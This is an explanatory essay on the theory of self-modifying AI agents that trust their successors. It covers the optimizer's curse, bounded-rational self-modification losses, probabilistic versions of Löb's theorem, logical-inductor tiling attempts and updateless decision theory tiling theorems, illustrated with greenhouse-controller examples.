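Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on proof-based agents includes "a very crude extension to probabilistic environments and expected utility", according to its abstract, which Yudkowsky reproduced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The abstract leaves open what basic decision rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities. A reply under the post concedes that the paper doesn't even partially solve the problems it raises about probabilistic agents and agents with limited computing power.

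Probabilities pose a problem because they are not *monotonic*. One fact can raise a probability and the next can lower it again. In logic, adding a premise never removes a theorem, so a valid proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later. In the greenhouse, seeing the warning lamp lit raised the probability of wilting from 0.31 to 0.66. If the agent also learns that somebody lit the lamp by hand, the probability falls back to 0.31.

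This undermines the division of labour between suggester and verifier. Suppose shading the plants is worthwhile only if the chance of wilting is above 0.5. An untrusted suggester could mention the lit lamp, leave out the person who lit it, and present a correct calculation that favours shading. A verifier that checked only the calculation would accept it. Another reply under the 2013 post gives non-monotonicity as the reason the separation won't work for expected-utility agents.

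Soares's target theorem avoids this by comparing expectations given o, the agent's whole observation, so the suggester can't leave out inconvenient evidence. But the verifier then needs a proof about the exact expectation, and without one the agent keeps its fallback even when there is strong evidence for leaving it.

Limited computing power causes a different problem. According to the post, "maximization is impossible, satisficing is too weak and Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified". A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level, so, like a meliorizer, it may settle for much less than it could get. Schmidhuber's criterion is the Gödel machine's rule for replacing its own program.

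A satisficer also doesn't reliably choose another satisficer as its successor. Alignment Forum's *Reflective stability* points out that it will approve one, but may also approve a maximizer because it expects the maximizer's results to be good enough. Similarly, Soares's parent could install a particular maximizer instead of another meliorizer if it could prove that the maximizer calculated exact expected utilities, and if the fallback and installation premises held.

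Yudkowsky still started with proofs because approval based on testing leaves a new chance of a disastrous mistake each time an agent rewrites itself. If that chance is 0.1% per rewrite and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is 63%. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, using them a thousand times adds no new risk. Approval based on estimates is more like testing, in that each rewrite adds risk.

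One commenter argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on one of them would probably never apply. In his post, Yudkowsky compares the paper to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working program like Deep Blue, but a person who can't give one is confused about chess. This is a fair defence of studying simplified agents, though it doesn't show that proof-based agents are the right simplification. Replacing proofs with estimates introduces an error that doesn't arise in the proof-based version.

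### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this error in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The *optimizer's curse* is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased. In their simplest example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

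The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, but it shrinks slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to publish a correction on this point, because an error in their simulation had made the effect look much weaker than it is:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
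| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, the chooser picks the best option nearly three times out of four but overestimates its value by 0.54 on average, so good choices don't require accurate forecasts.

An example with two options shows where the overestimate comes from and how to remove it. Suppose a controller compares two vent plans whose true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

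1. The estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and therefore a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The higher of two independent draws from a normal distribution averages 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen plan's estimate therefore averages 0.564 × 1.41, or about 0.80.
3. The true values and the errors are equally spread out, so on average half of any estimate is true value and half is error. A plan with an estimate of 1.2 is worth 0.6 on average.
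4. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages about 0.40.

The remedy, which follows from Bayes's rule, is to halve every estimate before reporting it. This brings the average report down to 0.40, the same as the average true value. In general, if the true values have mean zero and variance s², and the errors have variance n², each estimate should be multiplied by s²/(s² + n²). Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind and call them "disciplined skepticism".

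Halving both estimates doesn't change which is higher, so the controller chooses the same plan as before. Only its forecast improves, but that matters to a parent deciding whether to build such a controller. If the parent can get 0.6 without one, the uncorrected figure of 0.80 makes the controller look worth building, when building it would lose the parent 0.2 on average.

A more capable successor can make this worse because it compares more options. With the same distributions, the averages are:

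| Options compared | Highest estimate | True value of that option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Searching more widely also raises the true value of the chosen plan. But the exaggeration grows from 0.40 to 2.29, so the parent can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The parent might not even know how many plans the successor will consider. Halving works in every row because it corrects each estimate separately before the successor chooses.

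### When the highest estimate is worse than the fallback

In these examples all the estimates are equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, the curse affects the choice as well as the forecast.

Suppose the controller's fallback is known to be worth 0.5. The only alternative is a new plan from the same distribution as before, but now the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 3. The correct factor is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so the controller should try the new plan only if its estimate is above 5. A controller that simply takes the higher number tries it whenever the estimate is above 0.5, which happens 44% of the time, and the new plan is then worth only 0.28 on average.

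| How the controller chooses | Average forecast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The higher raw estimate | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| The higher corrected estimate | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The controller that maximizes its raw estimate does worse than one that never looks for a better plan, even though it forecasts three times as much utility. This can't happen to a suggester-verifier agent with a sound theory. When its estimates are corrected, the controller does slightly better than its fallback, and it tries the new plan only about 6% of the time.

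The correction also gives the parent a general reason to approve the successor. If each estimate the successor compares is the correct expected utility given everything it has worked out, then the plan with the highest estimate is at least as good in expectation as the fallback. The parent can average this comparison over whatever the successor might observe, as in Soares's derivation, without predicting any of its choices.

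But the successor has to know how spread out the true values and the errors are. Suppose the true values in the two-plan example have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the controller still assumes 1. It halves its estimates when it should multiply them by 0.2. Its forecasts for the plans it chooses then average 0.32, but those plans are worth 0.13 on average.

The spread of the true values can sometimes be learned from the estimates themselves. If a thousand estimates have a variance of 2 and their errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. In *hierarchical Bayesian analysis*, statisticians use what they learn about a group of cases to correct the estimate for each one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, and that the blogger's own paper on decision trees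 used it a year later. The method works best with many comparable cases, but a parent deciding whether to build the first successor of its kind may have none.

### Maximizing in stages

Yudkowsky ran into the curse while looking for conditions under which expected-utility maximizers tile. The report *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, which MIRI released in June 2014, summarises work from a workshop held that May.

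The agents in the report make one choice at each time step, then replace themselves with a successor. This replacement represents self-modification. The agents are "subjective" expected-utility maximizers because they use their own probabilities. Yudkowsky wanted a condition under which such an agent would choose a successor of the same kind, so that maximizing expected utility at each step would be a stable way to make decisions.

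The workshop found that one candidate condition failed because, under it, the optimizer's curse implied that maximizing at each stage was not optimal. An agent that maximizes expected utility then has a reason to build a successor that does something else.

The noisy vent plan shows how such a reason can arise, although it is much simpler than a staged series of choices. Suppose the parent knows how noisy the controller's estimates will be. The parent calculates an expected utility of 0.41 for a controller that picks the option with the higher raw estimate, and 0.50 for one that always follows its fallback. A parent that maximizes expected utility will therefore install the second controller, even though that controller does not maximize estimated expected utility.

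This wouldn't happen with exact expected utilities, since later stages would choose as the parent would with the same information. Correcting the estimates also solves the problem in the vent example. A staged version needs more than this correction, because each agent's estimate of an action depends on how well its successors will choose, and their choices depend on their own estimates. An agent that accepts its successors' forecasts without correcting them will overestimate the value of plans that leave the most decisions to those successors.

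To avoid the curse, Yudkowsky and the other participants constructed a function, η, that "should" allow maximizers to tile. The abstract calls it "extremely artificial". If η works, no general law prevents staged maximizers from tiling. But because η was built for this purpose, it gives little reason to expect that an ordinary agent's beliefs would have the right form. The participants were still looking for the necessary and sufficient condition for maximizers to tile.

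### Errors that grow with self-modification

If a successor's choices are slightly worse than the best available, its own successor's choices might be worse still. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) work out which kinds of imperfection can accumulate this way. They start from Everitt and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges future versions by its current utility function.

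At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and also the policy it will use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. Its total utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. There is no penalty for changing policy, and the change has no direct effect on the world.

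The imperfections are choosing actions that are not quite the best, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, and discounting the future too steeply. The table gives the greatest possible loss for each under the paper's formulas, with γ = 0.9:

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss | Can self-modification make it grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Total value up to 0.1 below the best at the start | 0.1 at step 1, 0.74 at step 20, 10 from step 45 | Yes |
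| Utility at each step wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | No |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 | 1.65 | No |
| Discounting by 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 8.5 out of a possible 20 | No |

Only imperfect choice gets worse. Tětek and colleagues call an agent an *ε-optimizer* if the expected value of what it does is within ε of the best available. If a self-modifying agent meets this standard at the start, its expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

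min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The tolerated loss grows with t because of discounting. A loss of size δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at step 1. The agent tolerates a loss of up to ε at step 1, so it tolerates a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t.

In a greenhouse version of the paper's example, watering is worth 1 each day and not watering is worth 0. Each day's policy installs the next day's, and the policies water the plants for 44 days and never again. With γ = 0.9, watering every day from day 45 onwards would add only 0.097 to the value on day 1, so the original agent is within 0.1 of the best possible. But the successor on day 45 gets 0 out of a possible 10.

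These limits are averages, so a particular run can go wrong much sooner. With the same numbers, the agent could install a policy that does nothing useful after some observation with a probability of 0.01. This costs up to 9 if the observation occurs, but only 0.09 on average. (The printed version of this example attaches the failure to the common observation instead of the rare one, which would cost far more than ε allows. The two were presumably swapped.)

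The other imperfections don't grow, and the limit on the loss they cause is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A perfect maximizer with slightly wrong beliefs judges every possible successor by those same beliefs, so it never installs one that it considers worse than itself. The loss can still be large. An error of 0.01 in its probabilities can cause eight times as much loss as an error of 0.01 in its utilities, because wrong predictions compound as it looks further ahead.

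The contrast between agents that can and can't modify themselves depends partly on a definition. A single policy that never changes could also water the plants for 44 days and then stop. Tětek and colleagues exclude this by requiring an unmodified ε-optimizer to stay within ε in every situation it might reach, including day 45. They require this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. The theorem therefore shows how much can go wrong when nobody holds later versions to the original standard. A parent that insisted on the standard in every situation would avoid the exponential loss.

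How bad this is also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers really care so little about day 45, they have lost almost nothing. But Tětek and colleagues think it likely that designers add discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and in that case they have lost most of what they wanted. The results are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that typical agents would deteriorate this much.

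A successor that estimates expected utility by rough calculation can be in the category that gets worse. Even if its beliefs are perfect, it won't always choose the action they favour if its calculations contain new errors each time. Telling the successor about these errors may not help much, because it would have to reason about them with the same faulty calculations. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse assumes that at least this reasoning about errors is accurate.

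A simpler guarantee applies when an agent's estimates are always within a known distance ε of the true values. Tětek and colleagues prove that maximizing the estimates then gets within 2ε of the best possible result. With errors of up to 0.05, for example, plans worth 0.80 and 0.70 could both be estimated at 0.75, so the agent could choose a plan that is 0.10 worse than the best.

The same arithmetic lets Soares's parent approve a maximizer that uses estimates. In the vent example, the controller's fallback was worth 0.54 and the parent's 0.50. Whatever the controller observes, the plan it estimates highest is worth at least the value of the controller's fallback minus 2ε. If the parent can prove that ε is at most 0.02, installing the controller is worth at least 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.50, and the target theorem holds without the soundness premise.

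This won't work for normally distributed errors, which have no maximum size. It also uses up the whole margin between the two fallbacks. As with the risk of failed installation, a long line of successors would need better and better fallbacks.

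## Maximizers that trust themselves without proofs

A parent rarely knows how large a more capable successor's errors can be. If the successor is the parent's own later self, the parent might instead trust it because it will compare actions in the same way. Löb's theorem blocks this kind of self-trust when the parent relies on proofs, but in 2013 Stuart Armstrong showed that the theorem does not carry over to probabilities.

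### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Consider an agent that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The counterpart of Löb's theorem would be that if the agent can prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 0.9, then φ is true", it can prove φ. Armstrong's counterexample uses a contradiction, such as 0 = 1:

1. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can also prove that it gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability of at least 0.95.
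2. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can therefore prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of at most 0.05.
3. "I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9" is now provably false. A false statement implies anything, so the agent can prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1".
4. If the counterpart of Löb's theorem held, the agent could then prove 0 = 1.

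The counterpart therefore fails for every consistent agent of this kind. An agent that relies on proofs can't take step 2. It can prove that 0 = 1 is false, but to conclude that it will never prove 0 = 1, it would have to prove its own consistency.

Löb's own argument fails for Armstrong's agent at the step where a theory proves that it has a proof. A proof can be checked with certainty, but the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately. If it assigns a sentence a probability of 0.9, it may be certain only that the probability is above 0.899. This margin can be arbitrarily small, but the argument works only if it is zero.

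Even without this obstacle, an agent that trusts itself needs probabilities that it can actually compute.

### Two attempts with logical inductors

Logical inductors assign computable probabilities to mathematical sentences. They work like a betting market in which programs called traders buy and sell bets on sentences, and the price of a bet is the sentence's probability. Prices adjust so that no trader in a large class can make unlimited profits from pricing mistakes. This guarantee holds only in the long run, so early prices may be almost arbitrary.

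Two forum posts in 2018 tried to show that a maximizer can tile if it uses a logical inductor. In the earlier post, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions. The proof assumes that the agent comes to value "I take an action" as highly as the particular action it is about to take, even if another algorithm chose a few of its past actions. Under this assumption, the agent eventually sees no gain in letting another algorithm choose its actions for a fixed number of steps.

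The other algorithm must follow a plan that the agent can calculate in advance. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that react to their surroundings, as any useful vent controller does. The number of steps must also be fixed, because each extra step of trust depends on the accuracy of another estimate. Similarly, a swimmer might be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, yet stay on shore for fear of giving up halfway.

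The later post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, looks only one step ahead. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the program that will choose next. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- **Abstract and concrete values agree.** If the agent will in fact take action 4, it values "I take an action" the same as "I take action 4".
- **The environment is fair.** An action and a choice of successor are worth the same whether a maximizer or some other program makes them.
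- **Strategy stealing works.** A maximizer at the next step could compute what a rival program would do there and copy it.
- **The agent trusts its later expectations.** This trust must survive the assumption that it takes a particular action, provided its later self will know whether it did.

If these assumptions hold at every step and ties go to the maximizer, a maximizer always installs another maximizer.

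An example in the post shows why strategy stealing matters. An environment rewards an agent for performing the "hamster dance". The agent is 80% sure that the next move is to raise its left arm, while another policy performs the dance perfectly. If a correct dance is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, raising the left arm is worth 0.8 and becoming the other policy is worth 1. If the agent could compute the other policy's next move, it could copy that move and remain a maximizer. Otherwise it has a reason to become a policy whose output it can't compute, even though the reward depends only on its moves.

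A parent with a more capable successor is often in the same position. If it can't copy the successor's choices, it may do better by letting the successor choose, even if the successor doesn't maximize expected utility.

The earlier post lists nine obstacles to tiling, and the later one goes back through them:

| Obstacle | Treatment in the one-step proof |
|---|---|
| Judging actions only by what they cause leads to losses in Newcomb-type problems | The agent judges an action by supposing that it takes it |
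| A long sequence of actions is so improbable that expectations given it are unreliable | The agent looks only one step ahead |
| The inductor may not find the sentences that describe its own situation | The agent refers to its past through the chain of programs that made its choices |
| A later self may have forgotten what the agent knows now | Unsolved |
| The agent can't predict a rival that reacts to its surroundings | Partly solved: only the later self must compute the rival's move |
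| Some environments punish maximizers | The fairness assumption excludes them |
| The agent gets no feedback on rewrites it doesn't make | Partly solved: only actions affect the environment |
| The proof may need the agent's own later actions spelled out | Avoided |
| Errors may accumulate over long chains of trust | Not addressed: the proof uses exact equalities |

The proof also requires the agent to always take the action it rates highest, so it fails if the agent sometimes experiments with other actions. But a logical inductor learns about rarely chosen actions only if the agent tries them now and then. If the agent never experiments, its expectations for untried actions can become nonsensical.

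A commenter also objected to the assumption about later expectations, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. The post's author replied that the proof needs only sentences whose truth is settled by the next step, but later became less confident in the assumption.

### Updateless decision theory

In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* that, as far as Demski knew, there was no tiling theorem for *updateless decision theory* (UDT). Demski and colleagues gave several in *Understanding Trust*.

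Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong in 2009. Most maximizers update their probabilities when they learn something and then use the new probabilities to choose an action. A UDT agent instead takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

In one of the problems that motivated UDT, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses to pay, because it can no longer win the $100. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay, so its way of deciding does not tile, whereas a UDT agent pays without rewriting itself.

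Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response to one observation at a time:

π*(o) = argmax_a E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here π* is the agent's policy, u is its utility, and argmax_a selects the action a with the highest value. The expectation uses the agent's original probabilities. The observation o appears only in the supposition "if I observe o, I do a".

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose twice between a red button and a green one. After the first choice, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second choice. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself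 to press red therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

In 2010, Dai fixed this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once:

π* = argmax_π E(u | π* = π).

This version, UDT 1.1, compares $10 for two greens with $5 for two reds and presses green. A UDT 1.0 agent stuck on red would gain from being rewritten to press green both times, so UDT 1.0 doesn't tile in this problem.

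### A short proof for agents that choose everything at once

Any policy π that includes self-modifications has an *effective policy*, eff(π), that behaves the same outwardly but never self-modifies. Suppose a robot resolders its circuits in the morning so that it will open the greenhouse vents in the evening. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to solder, and it still opens the vents in the evening.

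*Policy Fairness* is the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. An environment that punished agents for being written in C++ would violate it. Any tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because otherwise an environment could punish agents just for keeping their design.

Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. Let π_m be a self-modifying policy. Since eff(π_m) has no self-modifications left to remove, eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m). So π_m and eff(π_m) have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility, which means that every self-modifying policy ties with one that involves no self-modification.

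The proof doesn't depend on UDT 1.1 being a maximizer, so it would work equally well for an agent that chose the policy with the lowest expected utility. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied mainly because a single calculation fixes every choice, so no decision depends on trust in a later one. Such a calculation isn't feasible for a powerful agent, and it would violate the Vingean principle.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice while uncertain about the others. Theorem 2 covers it but needs a second assumption, *Policy Coordination*. This assumption requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good when the agent considers it separately. The button problem violates this condition because pressing green both times is the better policy, but an agent that expects to press red considers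 green worse at each choice.

Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. Policy Fairness implies that its effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at that observation looks at least as good as the self-modification. This contradicts the strict preference, because the effective policy's action involves no self-modification.

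This proof doesn't satisfy Demski and colleagues either. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, without considering how it makes them.

### Theorem 3

In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. Suppose it is choosing a response to an observation o, and one of its options, a_m, would force it to respond to another observation, ō, with ā. Let â_m be an action that looks like a_m from outside but modifies nothing.

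Write E(a, b) for the expected utility if the agent responds to o with a and to ō with b. A dash means that the agent makes no supposition about that response, so E(a, –) is the value UDT 1.0 uses to choose at o. Throughout, a ranges over actions that involve no self-modification. Two descriptions of the response to ō also matter:

- J is the response to ō in the best pair of responses: argmax_b max_a E(a, b).
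- K is the response to ō that looks best by itself: argmax_b E(–, b).

The agent can reason about "whatever J turns out to be" without having calculated J. The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | a_m forces only ā at ō | A self-modification changes one response, to a different observation, and can't force a further self-modification |
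| Fine-Grained Fairness | E(a_m, –) = E(â_m, ā) | Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to force it and giving that response anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | max_a E(a, J) ≥ max_a max_b E(a, b) | Relying on J, whatever it is, is worth at least as much as the best specific pair |
| Action Coordination | K = J, with probability 1 | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
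| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | π*(ō) = K, with probability 1 | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at ō |

Demski and colleagues state Faith in Joint Argmax for any subset of the actions at o, but the proof needs it only for those without self-modification. The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. E(a_m, –) = E(â_m, ā), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. E(â_m, ā) ≤ max_a E(a, ā), because â_m is one of the actions a can be.
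3. max_a E(a, ā) ≤ max_a max_b E(a, b), because ā is one of the possible responses to ō.
4. max_a max_b E(a, b) ≤ max_a E(a, J), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. max_a E(a, J) = max_a E(a, K), by Action Coordination.
6. max_a E(a, K) = max_a E(a, –), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure.

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best action without self-modification. Since a_m could be any self-modification, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to self-modify.

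The button problem is still excluded, because red looks best by itself while green belongs to the best pair. A variant in an appendix makes the stronger coordination assumption that learning one response never changes which response is best elsewhere. A greenhouse agent would violate this if the best vent setting depended on whether it had watered the plants.

### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

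In Theorem 3, the agent knows the rule behind its later choice, but the proof doesn't assume that it knows which action the rule will select. Demski and colleagues therefore call the result Vingean, but they have doubts about one assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to value its later action at least as highly as if it knew which action it would be. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before knowing what it is, and call the assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

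Suppose the greenhouse agent has to set the vents this evening and hasn't yet worked out how. If it waters now, opening the vents will be worth 0.8 and leaving them half open 0.6. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its evening calculation will favour opening them. Waiting to decide is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. Rewriting itself so that it is certain to open the vents is worth 0.8, so the agent prefers the rewrite.

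Faith in Joint Argmax requires the value of waiting to be at least 0.8. This value is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.6, so it reaches 0.8 only if the agent is certain that it will open the vents.

Demski and colleagues don't mention it, but this holds for any numbers. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure make the agent certain that it will choose J. If its probabilities obey the ordinary rules, the value of leaving the choice open is an average over the later actions it might take. That average can equal the value of the best pair only if the agent is certain that, given that it acts well now, its later action will be one of the best. So unless several actions tie for best, the agent can already predict its later action.

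The Vingean principle therefore fails for agents with coherent probabilities and no ties. It could still hold for an agent that hasn't finished its calculations, since that agent may have incoherent probabilities, but Theorem 3 doesn't describe how such an agent should reason.

### What self-trust guarantees

Under Soares's theorem, a parent may build a similar successor, and doing so is at least as good as the fallback. In the theorems for UDT, the successor is the agent itself at another observation, and the agent has no strict preference for changing it. The UDT theorems don't guarantee how well the agent will do. An agent with absurd beliefs could satisfy every assumption and trust itself completely. It could still rewrite itself if doing so ties with leaving its code alone.

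Another difference is that Soares's proof relies on a causal graph, while Demski and colleagues deliberately leave time and causality out of their formalism because UDT avoids causal notions. Nothing in the formalism prevents an agent from modifying its past, so whoever sets up a decision problem has to exclude this, along with endless loops of self-modification. Demski and colleagues aren't convinced that this is the best approach, partly because it requires every self-modification to succeed with certainty.

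Leaving out causes also makes Fine-Grained Fairness questionable. Suppose the agent's evening calculation is useful because it will reveal which vent setting is better:

| Calculation favours | Probability | Value of opening | Value of half open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Half open | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the agent leaves itself alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81. Forcing the vents open gives 0.78, and forcing them half open gives 0.54, so the agent has good reason to trust its later self.

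But if the agent supposes that it *chooses* half open, it can infer that its calculation favoured this setting, which is then worth 0.9. Fine-Grained Fairness would also value the forced setting at 0.9 instead of 0.54. This is like expecting the plants to wilt because somebody lit the warning lamp by hand. The assumption is false for an agent that reasons correctly here, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply, even though the point of Vingean reflection is to trust a later self who knows more.

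The Limited Self-Modification assumption is also severe, since a real rewrite may change a machine's response to everything it observes. Demski and colleagues hope to weaken it but expect some limits to remain, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change within a finite time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a related question in computability theory, whether any procedure that always finishes can evaluate a proposed self-modification. It traces one kind of failure to self-reference and concludes that restrictions such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals can remove this failure, but better proxies for success can't.

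### Agents that haven't finished thinking

Another weakness is that the proof of Theorem 3 places one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A framework by Paul Christiano and others allows this without contradiction, but no feasible computer could run it. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical inductors instead and treating unfinished calculation as a kind of uncertainty, which they call *computational uncertainty*.

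UDT relies on the agent's original beliefs, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The agent therefore needs to benefit from later thinking without giving up useful commitments. A variation on the coin problem shows the intended behaviour. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If the predictor decides whether to pay by considering what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent's best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent's best policy is to pay regardless of what they show.

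UDT thus uses the evidence in one case and ignores it in the other. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

They suggest treating the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence that describes all of tomorrow's beliefs is much longer than any sentence the inductor considers today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. The main one requires today's probability for a statement to equal the average of the probabilities the agent might assign tomorrow. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to assign 0.8 or 0.4 tomorrow, it should assign 0.6 today.

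An inductor could satisfy these rules by being certain that its beliefs won't change overnight, but it would then assign zero probability to any change that did happen. Demski and colleagues therefore consider the proposal incomplete. They conjecture that adding more rules would allow a tiling theorem. One such rule is that the expected values of two quantities should add up to the expected value of their sum. Another is that an agent that believes something about every number should believe it about each particular number. They have not yet proved such a theorem, and they describe the results they hope for as "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

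### Work since March 2025

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. This error does not grow along the chain of comparisons, so the agent values self-modifying at most ε more than leaving itself unchanged. In the first vent example, ε would be 0.02.

The follow-up considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results. In one version, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but on a shrinking share of occasions. Its average preference for self-modification then tends to zero. Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn this by trying the equivalent ordinary actions, without having to make any irreversible rewrites.

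However, the setting is much narrower. An agent that makes a decision only once can't learn this way, and a low average doesn't rule out a single disastrous rewrite. If one combination of actions is best, the agent eventually chooses it almost every time, so its later choice becomes easy to predict.

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, dates from September 2025. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), it grew out of a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of logical induction, to improve the theorems by adding communication between instances of a UDT agent. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. In the new one, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, which is closer to the situation of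 a real greenhouse controller that might lose power when it switches on a pump.

Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research mentoring program MATS, Demski now models trust with two logical inductors that update on what they learn. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress in AI, and Demski asks when one should trust the other.

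## A world model shared by parent and successor

Demski's two logical inductors can hold different beliefs about the same question. In Soares's graph the parent and successor have no room to disagree in this way, because both of their theories prove statements about a single set of probabilities. The inequality that the successor's verifier checks is

E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := a′)] ≥ E_oa[U | O′ = o′, do(A′ := π′_fb(o′))].

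Here E_oa is the parent's expectation, given that it has observed o and done a. The successor contributes only its observation o′, which comes from a finite set that Soares fixes in advance. The main derivation averages these inequalities using the parent's probability for each o′. The result equals the parent's expected utility only because the weights and values come from the same model.

### What the successor may learn

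The successor can still come to hold beliefs that the parent doesn't. Suppose the parent thinks there is a 30% chance that the greenhouse glass lets through most of the sun's heat. Opening the vents fully is worth 0.8 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. After a month of temperature readings, the successor may be 95% sure that the heat gets through, and open the vents fully where the parent would have left them half open. This is harmless if every possible month of readings is one of the values of O′, because the parent's expectation already accounts for what the successor would conclude from each.

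If the controller's prior differs from the parent's, it can choose an action that the parent expects to be worse. Suppose the controller starts out 60% sure that the glass lets the heat through, and has no readings yet. It values opening the vents at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, while the parent values it at 0.59. If both value leaving the vents half open at 0.65, the controller opens them and the parent counts this as a loss of 0.06. The controller's proof that 0.68 ≥ 0.65 is sound, so the soundness premise can't prevent the loss. The architecture premise fails, because it requires proofs about the parent's expectations and the controller's proof is about its own.

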